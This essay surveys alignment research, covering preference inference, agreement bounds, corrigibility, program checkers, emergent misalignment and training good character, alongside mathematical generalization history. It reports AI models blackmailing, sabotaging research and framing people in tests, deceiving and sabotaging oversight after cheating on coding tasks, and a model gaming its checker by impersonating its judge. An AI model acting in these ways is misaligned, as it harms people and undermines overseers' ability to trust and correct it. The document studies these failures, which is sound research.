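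"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. The resulting policy, π = p(R), specifies what the person does in every situation. Suppose we know π completely and want to find R.

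Suppose Ana always drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. Here are three explanations:

- Ana is rational. Her usual drink is worth 1 to her at that time of day and the other is worth 0, and she picks the better one.
- Ana is anti-rational. Her usual drink is worth −1 and the other is worth 0, and she picks the worse one.
- Ana is indifferent. Both drinks are always worth 0, and she has her habits anyway.

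A robot trying to please Ana should bring her coffee if she's rational and tea if she's anti-rational, and need not bring either if she's indifferent. Watching her for longer won't help, because all three explanations already predict everything she does. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, since the planner might ignore the reward function. Whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some compatible reward function.

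When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any explanation of Ana's behaviour determines her policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The three explanations above add little to the policy, so they are all about as simple as an explanation can be. The rational one, for example, adds only that whatever Ana does is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and she picks the option with the highest value.

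Simplicity also can't distinguish the correct explanation from its exact opposite. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. The reversal takes only a few extra lines of code, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

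The correct explanation is probably more complex than the three above, because it has to describe real biases in detail. For instance, people who have just seen an irrelevant number will pay more or less for things because of it, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct explanation is more complex, but they don't prove it. Their results on simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language. We could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character, but we would have to know the explanation first.

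### Assumptions that restore an answer

To infer what people want, we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake. Observing behaviour can't establish these. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, choosing each option with a probability proportional to e^value. If Ana picked coffee over tea on 90% of mornings, coffee must be worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than tea. This assumption rules out the anti-rational and indifferent explanations. But it also implies that someone who smokes on 90% of their breaks likes smoking, even if they are desperate to quit. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and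 estimated them together with the person's preferences.

Looking at how someone reaches a decision can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is playing as if he holds that pair. Alice stays in. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two motives rank the outcomes in opposite orders but lead to the same action.

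If we could see that her decision depends on a calculation about the cards, we would conclude that she wants the money. But to see this, we must already know which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's behaviour, and that takes further assumptions.

### Agreement among many agents

An impossibility result can also show that a task takes too many resources, even if it's possible in principle. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats alignment as a communication problem among N agents, some human and some AI, who must agree about M objectives. The bounds below are from the revised version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026).

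Each objective assigns a score from 0 to 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different private information and different beliefs about which state the world is in. They exchange messages and update their beliefs. They have agreed when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

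Nayebi proves that in some cases every method of reaching agreement requires a number of bits at least proportional to

M · N² · log(1/ε),

even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. For a broad class of methods, in which each bit shifts beliefs by only a limited amount and the agents first settle on common starting beliefs, the bound rises to

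M · N² · (D·ν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. Agreement is still possible, because Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches it. But if 100 yes-or-no features describe a state, D is about 10³⁰, and nobody can exchange that many bits.

Agents with limited computing power may do worse. If they learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples, and their beliefs differ only about a very rare state, they may need about 1/ν samples to notice the difference. In Nayebi's extreme case, ν shrinks exponentially as D grows, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially. A difference that small has almost no effect on expected scores, so this matters only if the agents must get that one state right, as they might if it is a catastrophe.

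Nayebi's most dramatic figure is for a procedure that makes limited agents behave almost like ideal ones. With two agents and one objective, the upper bound on its number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. The procedure may need fewer steps than that, and other procedures might be much faster.

The lower bounds prove that difficult sets of objectives exist, but not that human values form one, so Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable goes further than the proofs. The first bound is also small unless M is enormous. With ten agents, five objectives and ε = 0.001, it comes to about 5,000 bits, or roughly 100 words of text, ignoring a constant factor. If people's values are closely related, learning about one may also reveal a lot about the others. Agreement also isn't the same as alignment, since an AI could agree with people about how bad an outcome is and still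 bring it about.

The bounds are more useful as a guide to what would make the task feasible:

- Few objectives: the group can choose a short list that everyone accepts instead of trying to cover every value.
- Structure in the task: if only 10 of the 100 features affect the objectives, D falls from 10³⁰ to 1,024. With the numbers above and ν = 0.1, the larger bound is then about 56,000 bits.
- Safety-critical cases: the agents can concentrate on the states where a mistake would be disastrous and accept some disagreement elsewhere.

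In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi proposes five objectives for corrigibility, in strict order of priority, so that an agent never gives up deference to people or a working off-switch to do its task better. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can verify that an arbitrary agent, which someone may have hacked, will stay safe forever. However, overseers can efficiently check whether an agent stays safe over a limited number of steps, and they can repeat the check.

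### Using an impossibility proof

A proof of impossibility depends on its assumptions, so researchers can look for an assumption to drop. Rice's theorem, like the proofs about gates, allows a checker that rejects programs it can't analyze. Operating systems use such a checker for eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run in the core of the system. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, and if it rejects a safe one, the programmer can write a simpler version.

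A checker of this kind always misses some safe programs. Pérez-Acle constructs an example, a program that searches for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept, and breaks the rule only if it finds one. If the checker never approves an unsafe program, the search never succeeds, so the program is safe but the checker can't approve it. Missing this program does no harm, because nobody needs it.

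Cruder checks can reject more safe models. Pérez-Acle tried approving only those small finite models that contain no forbidden operation anywhere. This check accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

Developers can also change the rule. We can never confirm "never deletes a file" by watching a program, because it might delete one at the next step. But we can confirm "records a request for approval before its first change to a file" as soon as the program has made the request and then the change. Pérez-Acle recommends writing rules in this form where possible, so that an observed action is enough to show that the program complied. For rules that don't fit this form, a monitor can block the forbidden operation when the program attempts it.

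Impossibility results mislead people when they cover a much wider class than anything developers would build. Rice's theorem covers every possible program, including ones that contain a copy of their own checker, so it gives little reason to think a particular AI system is unverifiable. The practical obstacles are that nobody has a precise definition of alignment to check against, and that a trained network may have no short proof of safety that anyone can find. Program obfuscation is a more relevant warning, because it concerns what efficient methods can learn from one finished program.

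Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is closer to real cases. An AI that watches a smoker has to decide whether the smoking is a preference or a mistake, even though nobody seriously thinks that people always choose what they like least.

Hostile programs may also become more plausible if developers train a model repeatedly against the same checker. The model doesn't need to contain the checker's code, because training can reward any behavior that gets past the checker. This happened when Kenton and colleagues' model learned to impersonate its judge.

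## Training a broad disposition or a narrow behaviour

Developers could try to give a model a good general character instead of training it against a fixed checker, and hope that its character covers situations nobody thought to check. Experiments can show whether it is easier to train a model into a general character or into one specific behaviour, and whether this approach is practical depends partly on the answer.

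The question here is what a learning algorithm finds easily, which differs from what a researcher finds easy to solve. The problem solver Pólya describes deliberately chooses a wider problem because it suggests a method. A training algorithm only adjusts a network's parameters to fit its examples, and several very different dispositions may fit them.

### From insecure code to robbing banks

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this effect from a jailbreak, because the model may still refuse openly harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions get worse.

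In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect, so the extra training alone did not cause the misalignment. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

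The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and a grader returns only a score, which carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

They looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective seemed to represent a toxic persona. Adding it to the original model's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

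Wrong answers don't always have such broad effects. When Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Fine-tuning on human-written text produced broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent. The strongest results come from data that another model wrote to be consistently wrong, but real training data is rarely wrong so consistently.

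### Forcing a model to be bad at one thing

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Anna Soligo, Ed Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda studied why a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't otherwise behave normally, even if it can learn to. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

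Mixing in good advice from other fields didn't produce a model that gave bad medical advice without being broadly misaligned. The model still became broadly misaligned when only one in six examples was bad. Reducing that to about one in twelve brought broad misalignment down to 0%, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

What worked was to penalize any change outside medicine. Training normally minimizes a loss, a number that measures how poorly the model fits its examples. Soligo and colleagues minimized

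loss on bad medical advice + β · (change in behaviour on other topics),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the answers of the original model and the fine-tuned one. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

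β had to be large enough. With a weaker penalty, a model could score 0% on the general questions and still become misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to its parameters. It had learned the broad disposition, and the penalty had only kept it too weak to notice. A developer who tested only the model's answers would have missed this.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and broad solutions in three set-ups, which differed in how many parameters training could adjust:

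- Efficiency: they scaled each solution up and down to find the size at which it fitted the medical examples best. The broad solution always reached a lower loss, and usually needed a smaller change to the model's parameters to do so.
- Stability under noise: they replaced the learned parameters x with √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y, where y is random noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, this gives 0.8x + 0.6y. The narrow solution's loss rose faster in every set-up.
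- Stability in training: they took a narrow model, removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical examples. It became broadly misaligned.

The first result is odd because a model that is bad at everything fits bad medical advice better than a model that specializes in it, even though every training example was medical.

One of the researchers suggested an answer in the discussion under the post. The narrow model has to decide whether a question is medical, and the usual loss punishes confident mistakes severely. For each example, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training answer. Suppose the broad model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.11. The narrow model gives 0.95 when it recognizes a medical question, but it misses one in 20 and gives those answers a probability of 0.001. Its average loss is

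0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 6.9 ≈ 0.39.

The narrow model does better on 19 questions out of 20 and still has more than three times the loss.

A commenter objected that models are very good at telling when a question is medical. Another replied that a little doubt is enough. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, and a model that hedges on it will fit the example slightly less well than one that gives bad advice regardless. This explanation, which was still a hypothesis when they discussed it, predicts that a narrow model will be less confident in its bad advice when a question seems less medical.

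Another commenter thought the result needed less explaining, because the penalty has nothing to do with the medical examples and we should expect it to make the model fit them worse. This is a good point, and it makes "narrow" the stricter requirement, since the model must give bad medical advice while changing nothing else. The broad solution is easier because it allows any behaviour outside medicine, but that doesn't explain why the model misbehaves there. For that we need something like the toxic persona, a concept from the model's original training that links bad medical advice to bad behaviour in general.

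### How solid is the effect?

Later experiments partly support this account. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether training would settle on a different solution. No strong run stayed better aligned on general questions while fitting the narrow examples equally well. They could also use a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how it would score on those questions afterward. This fits the idea that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model.

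*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, much as Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples were enough. This apparent quick realignment was largely due to the length of the responses. After matching the lengths, the researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

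According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate of misalignment can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, or when the same judge uses a different threshold. The usual measure also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. So the 40% above is specific to one model, one set of questions and one judge. The comparison between narrow and broad solutions depends less on the judge, because loss and the size of the parameter change can be measured without one. As of November 2026, researchers still disagreed about why narrow data has such broad effects.

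### Teaching reasons instead of refusals

Developers instead want good behaviour to carry over. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to achieve this in Anthropic's Claude models. Their tests put an AI agent in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

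They began with the narrow approach: they generated thousands of situations similar to the tests and trained on only the transcripts in which the model behaved well. Next they changed the responses so that the model also discussed its ethical reasons. Finally they trained on quite different material, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The table shows the results, with data measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

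| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training directly on test-like situations reduced misbehaviour on the tests without a matching improvement on held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which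 had the newer training.

The datasets differed in more than breadth, so the results don't show that broad training beats narrow training. Adding reasons cut misbehaviour from 15% to 3% while the situations stayed close to the tests. Quality mattered just as much for the advice data. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Advice about dilemmas is also a fairly narrow kind of conversation. The reasoning in the responses seems to be what carried over, and a wide range of topics without good reasoning would probably have achieved little.

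Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's expectations about AI. They suspected that Claude misbehaved in the tests because its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in unfamiliar situations it fell back on its original training data, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude misbehaved considerably more when the AI in a test scenario had a different name.

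Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well. None of the stories was about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. With a large, well-constructed set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit persisted after later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter. They made the characters psychologically healthy, but think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

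### How far good behaviour carries over

Seven months later, another Anthropic team gave a less encouraging assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team says it studies models' internal activity partly to anticipate how training will affect alignment.

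The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that worked best out of many they tried, and a blackmail rate of 19% is still high. Some of their findings also agree with Lindsey's. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the model had learned facts about a character without fully adopting it.

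Narrow training can also do better than these results suggest. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten failures, one at a time, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods greatly reduced the failure they targeted. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, to audits with long conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

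This is good evidence that a fix for one failure can work beyond the cases used to train it. It's weaker evidence about character, because success meant reducing a particular, well-understood failure. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that audits are only a proxy for misbehaviour in real use, and that nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

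### From training to research problems

In the emergent misalignment experiments, the broad solution was easier to find than the narrow one in the sense that it achieved a lower loss with a smaller change in parameters. This doesn't demonstrate the inventor's paradox for alignment research, because a researcher looking for a proof or a training method isn't minimizing anything of the kind, and none of these experiments compared researchers who worked on broad problems with researchers who worked on narrow ones.

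The broad solution also seems to have been easy only because the model already had a concept to build on. Similarly, automated provers completed Boolos's inference quickly once someone had given them the right definition. Neither case is evidence that a wider problem is easier for someone who has yet to find the concept. A model that learns the broad solution may also behave in ways its developers didn't ask for. For example, a company might want a model to imitate a bad doctor, perhaps to train medical students, and get one that recommends robbing banks.

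Kutasov and colleagues treated Claude's blackmailing of people in tests as a symptom and asked how to make good behaviour carry over to situations unlike those in training, rather than how to stop the blackmail itself. This let them keep the blackmail tests out of the training data and use them to check each proposed method. Training on the tests would have improved the scores but made them much less informative.

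But the wider question is harder to answer completely. Kutasov and colleagues can't rule out that Claude would still do serious harm in some situations, however many tests it passes. Chen and colleagues could hand their problem to AI agents because each failure had a public benchmark that measured progress. For some problems, such as one particular jailbreak, Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on the cases that matter. They rejected this approach for blackmail because they believed it reflected a much broader failure, and Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in unfamiliar situations later supported that belief.

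## How to judge whether a generalization will help

Mathematicians often have to commit to a more general problem before they know whether it is the right one, as Anthropic's researchers did with blackmail. The more general statement may turn out to be false or useless.

In a 1900 lecture, David Hilbert said that we often fail to solve a problem because we haven't seen it as "a single link in a chain of related problems". He added that specializing was probably even more important than generalizing. *The Method of Undetermined Generalization and Specialization* (Zeilberger, 1995) points out that Hilbert's advice doesn't tell anyone how to find the right generalization. It suggests starting the proof anyway, leaving parts of the general statement blank, and filling them in as the proof requires, as in a crossword.

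### Filling in the blanks

Zeilberger's example is the Dinitz conjecture, which Fred Galvin proved in the 1990s. Each cell of an n-by-n grid has its own list of n permitted colours. The conjecture is that we can always choose a colour for each cell from its list so that no colour appears twice in any row or column. This is easy if all the lists are the same or if no two lists share a colour. Zeilberger spent many hours on the cases in between without success.

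We might try induction by colouring some of the cells red, removing them and continuing with the rest. But the remaining cells don't form a square grid, and some of their lists are now shorter. The conjecture doesn't cover this case, so the induction needs a more general statement.

We can treat each cell as a point and link two points if their cells share a row or column. The general statement is that, for any network in class X whose lists satisfy condition Y, we can choose each point's colour from its list so that linked points have different colours. X and Y are blanks to be filled in.

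Zeilberger then turns each link into an arrow, because only one of the two linked points has to avoid the other's colour. The directions of the arrows in the grid are a third blank, Z. Each cell has 2(n−1) links, so a balanced choice of directions gives it n−1 outgoing arrows, one fewer than the n colours on its list. A natural guess for Y is therefore that every point has more colours on its list than outgoing arrows.

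The induction now determines X. Suppose we colour some points red, no two of them linked, and then remove them. Every other point with red on its list loses a colour, so to keep satisfying Y it must also lose an outgoing arrow, which happens if it had an arrow to one of the removed points. So X must be the class of networks in which every set of points S has a subset with no links inside it and an arrow into it from every other point in S. This definition completes the proof of the general statement.

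We still have to choose the arrows in the grid. We number the cells from 0 to n−1 so that each number appears once in every row and column. Then we draw arrows from smaller to larger numbers along rows, and from larger to smaller along columns. In a 3-by-3 grid, for example, a cell numbered 1 has an arrow to the 2 in its row and another to the 0 in its column. In general, a cell numbered k has n−1−k outgoing arrows along its row and k along its column, for a total of n−1.

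A 1962 theorem by David Gale and Lloyd Shapley about stable marriages shows that the grid belongs to X. The rows represent men, the columns women, and the cells in S the couples allowed to marry. Each arrow goes from one couple to another that their shared member prefers. The theorem provides a set of marriages such that, in every other allowed couple, at least one member prefers the person they married. That couple's cell therefore has an arrow to a married couple's cell, as X requires.

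Zeilberger acknowledges that this reconstruction relies on hindsight. Galvin found the proof in another way. Other researchers had already published the right Y and Z, and the mathematician Noga Alon said that the moral of the proof was "Know where to look things up". The example therefore shows only that the method could have led to the proof. But the method is more specific than advice to generalize, because what the proof requires determines how general the statement should be. The stability condition in prover–estimator debate plays the same role as X.

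A problem from the 2014 International Mathematical Olympiad is a simpler example. Every coin in a collection is worth 1/n for some whole number n, and the total is at most 99½. The task is to prove that we can divide the coins into 100 groups worth at most 1 each. Suppose two of the coins are worth 1/6 each, and we want to replace them with a single coin worth 1/3. vEnhance (2020) observes in *Circular optimization* that this can't make the division impossible if the claim is true, because the claim also covers the new collection.

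Now suppose one coin is worth 1. It needs its own group, which leaves at most 98½ to divide into 99 groups. The original claim doesn't cover this, but the claim for N groups and a total of at most N − ½ does. Here too, we can work out how to generalize by looking at the step we want to take.

### Three famous problems

For centuries mathematicians worked on Fermat's last theorem one exponent, or one family of exponents, at a time. By 1993 they had confirmed it for every exponent up to four million. The successful approach began in the 1980s, when Gerhard Frey considered what would follow from a solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ. It would give a curve

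y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

with very strange properties. Kenneth Ribet proved in 1986 that this curve could not be modular. A curve of this type, called an elliptic curve, is modular if the numbers of solutions to its equation modulo each prime match the coefficients of a certain highly symmetric function. A conjecture dating from the 1950s held that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular, so proving it would also prove Fermat's last theorem.

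In 1994, Andrew Wiles, with Richard Taylor's help on one step, finished proving the conjecture for a large class of elliptic curves that includes Frey's. Other mathematicians proved the rest by 2001. Wiles had chosen a statement broad enough for the new tools to apply, but he didn't try to prove more than he needed.

The history of the Poincaré conjecture includes two generalizations. The original conjecture concerns closed three-dimensional spaces, which are finite and have no edge. It says that if every loop in such a space can shrink to a point, the space can be deformed into a sphere. One generalization extended the conjecture to all dimensions. Stephen Smale settled dimensions five and above around 1960, and Michael Freedman settled dimension four in 1982. Higher dimensions were easier because they have more room. If two discs cross in five-dimensional space, a slight push separates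 them, but in three dimensions it may not. Because the proofs depended on this extra room, they left the original three-dimensional case open.

The generalization that worked was still about three-dimensional spaces, but it covered a wider class of them. William Thurston conjectured that we can cut any closed three-dimensional space into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries. Richard Hamilton proposed finding these geometries with an equation that smooths out a space's curvature much as heat spreads through metal. Grigori Perelman overcame the remaining difficulties in 2002 and 2003. He also found a shortcut that proves the Poincaré conjecture without proving all of Thurston's conjecture.

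The Weil conjectures, which André Weil published in 1949, are about counting the solutions of polynomial equations in finite number systems, such as the remainders after division by a prime p. For an elliptic curve, the number of solutions, including one extra point at infinity, differs from p + 1 by at most 2√p. When p = 101, the number is between 82 and 122. The last of the conjectures to be proved gives similar bounds for equations in any number of variables.

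Alexander Grothendieck built a general theory to try to prove the Weil conjectures. He also proposed the "standard conjectures", which were more general still and would have implied the last Weil conjecture. Nobody could prove the standard conjectures, but in 1973 Pierre Deligne proved the last Weil conjecture without them, using Grothendieck's existing theory and an idea from the study of modular forms.

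Deligne's proof also generalizes on a smaller scale. In a number system with q elements, a set of solutions of dimension d has certain numbers α attached to it. Deligne needed to prove that |α| is at most q^(d/2), but his main argument gave only q^(d/2 + 1/2). This weaker bound held for every such set of even dimension, so he could apply it to k copies of the original set multiplied together. The product has dimension kd, and αᵏ is one of its numbers. Hence

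|α|ᵏ ≤ q^(kd/2 + 1/2), so |α| ≤ q^(d/2 + 1/(2k)).

As k grows, the excess disappears. A weak bound for all sets therefore gives the exact bound for each one.

Something similar happened in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture. This is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Ketan Mulmuley had developed an ambitious programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, to answer a question that the proofs settle, but according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, neither proof uses it.

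In all three histories, the successful generalization came with a tool that worked on the wider class. Extending Poincaré's question to all dimensions also brought new tools, but they depended on something that three-dimensional space lacks. The standard conjectures would have been enough, but nobody had a tool for proving them. But the three histories are famous successes, and people rarely write histories of generalizations that led nowhere.

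### Can anyone teach this?

In a 1979 experiment, Alan Schoenfeld tested whether students could learn strategies like Pólya's. Seven university students worked on the same problems for the same amount of time and saw the same solutions. Four of them also received a list of five strategies, with explanations of how the solutions used them. These four did significantly better on new problems that resembled the practice ones.

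Seven students are too few to establish much. Schoenfeld later compared 11 students who took an intensive month-long course in problem solving with 8 who took a programming course, and the first group improved much more. That comparison was still small, and Schoenfeld taught the problem-solving course himself, so a less skilled teacher might not have done as well.

The five strategies in the 1979 experiment were drawing a diagram, looking for an induction, arguing by contradiction, trying a similar problem with fewer variables, and setting subgoals. None of these is generalizing, and trying fewer variables usually makes the problem smaller. The experiment therefore supports teaching explicit strategies, but it doesn't test the inventor's paradox.

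Schoenfeld also explained why Pólya's advice so often fails in the classroom. A suggestion like "look at special cases" covers at least a dozen techniques, and students have to learn each one and when to use it. For a problem with a whole-number parameter, it may mean trying 1, 2, 3 and 4 and looking for a pattern. For one about the roots of polynomials, it may mean choosing polynomials that are easy to factor. "Generalize" is probably just as vague. Adding a parameter to an integral and strengthening an induction hypothesis are both ways of generalizing, but being good at one doesn't make someone good at the other.

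Schoenfeld's most relevant finding may be about when to stop. He recorded students working on unfamiliar problems, and in roughly 60% of attempts they quickly chose an approach and kept to it however badly it was going. After his course, this happened in fewer than 20% of attempts. Throughout the course, he asked students what they were doing, why, and how it would help. Someone working on a generalization can ask the same questions.

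### Checks to make early

Checking small cases is usually the easiest test. In Zeilberger's reconstruction, three points with arrows running round in a circle show that X cannot include every network of arrows. Each point has one outgoing arrow, so Y requires only two colours per list. If all three lists contain the same two colours, there is no solution, because all three points are linked to each other and need different colours. A similar check would have caught the theorem prover's false statement about rotating lists.

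A puzzle about lamps has both a good and a bad generalization. Each lamp in a network has a switch that flips it and every lamp linked to it. The puzzle is whether we can always turn all the lamps off if they all start on. For rectangular grids, it was a conjecture for several years that we can, until Klaus Sutner proved in 1989 that we can for every network. The bad generalization is to allow any starting pattern as well. This is false for two linked lamps with only one lit, because each switch flips both lamps, so one of them is always on.

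Testing small cases can't expose every over-generalization. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says that, for some fixed δ above 0, deciding whether a formula with n variables and three literals per clause can be satisfied takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. This implies P ≠ NP. No collection of small formulas could refute the hypothesis, because it is about how the running time grows. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in 2026, but P ≠ NP remains open. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP only from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

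A general problem may also contain one that nobody can solve. If a proposed method would decide whether any polynomial equation has an integer solution, we can reject it without reading the details. This check works only when we know that a problem is impossible. The same question about solutions that are fractions stayed open for more than 50 years after the integer case was settled. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model settled it in October 2026 by proving that no algorithm exists. In alignment, a method for verifying every program fails this check because of Rice's theorem.

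Generalizing also discards information that the solution may need. For example, the most general version of P ≠ NP would cover computers with access to any oracle, a box that answers some fixed type of question in one step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that this version is false for some oracles. With an oracle for all problems in PSPACE, for instance, finding a solution is as easy as checking one. So an argument that would work equally well with every oracle can't prove P ≠ NP. A proof has to use some fact about how ordinary computers work. The proof that IP = PSPACE uses such a fact, because it turns the formula itself into a polynomial.

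It also helps to work out beforehand how to get back to the original problem. One example is the problem of how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. Kenneth Falconer proved in 1981 that at least five are needed if the colouring is measurable, which roughly means that each colour's region has a well-defined area. But the original problem also allows colourings that aren't measurable, so Falconer's proof left open whether four colours could be enough. Aubrey de Grey proved in 2018 that they can't.

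An OpenAI model has since proved that five colours aren't enough either. As Gasarch (2026) explains in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, the model first proved that any colouring with five colours would yield what it called a weak measurable colouring with five. It then proved that no weak measurable colouring with five colours exists. Because of the first step, this result applies to the original problem, whereas Falconer's theorem does not.

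Finally, researchers need some way to recognize partial success. The Riemann hypothesis states that the important zeros of a certain function all have real part ½. If someone proves that none has real part above some number less than 1, the gap between that number and ½ shows how much is left to prove. In October 2026 an OpenAI model got this number down to 7/8, a quarter of the way from 1 to ½. Before that, nobody had excluded a strip of any fixed width. The Alignment Research Center gained a way to measure its progress when it set the goal of beating random sampling.

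A generalization that fails one of these checks can still be worth fixing. For example, requiring stable arguments excluded the cases where debate had failed. But if the generalization keeps needing new exceptions, the original problem may be better to work on.

### Handing the problem to an AI system

AI has made precise generalizations much easier to try. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. The best previous algorithm that made no random choices exceeded linear time by a factor that grows extremely slowly, and removing that factor had been an open problem for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they then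 verified and simplified the work.

The problem suited an AI system because it was already precise, and anyone could tell what would count as a solution. Researchers can also give an AI system an equally precise general statement about networks or agents, perhaps with its negation and several narrower versions. They might then learn in hours that their conjecture is false. Hilton and colleagues had worked on theirs for about six months before an AI system found the counterexample.

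According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and in October published results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of these 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Since most attempts produced nothing, a failure to refute a conjecture is only weak evidence for it.

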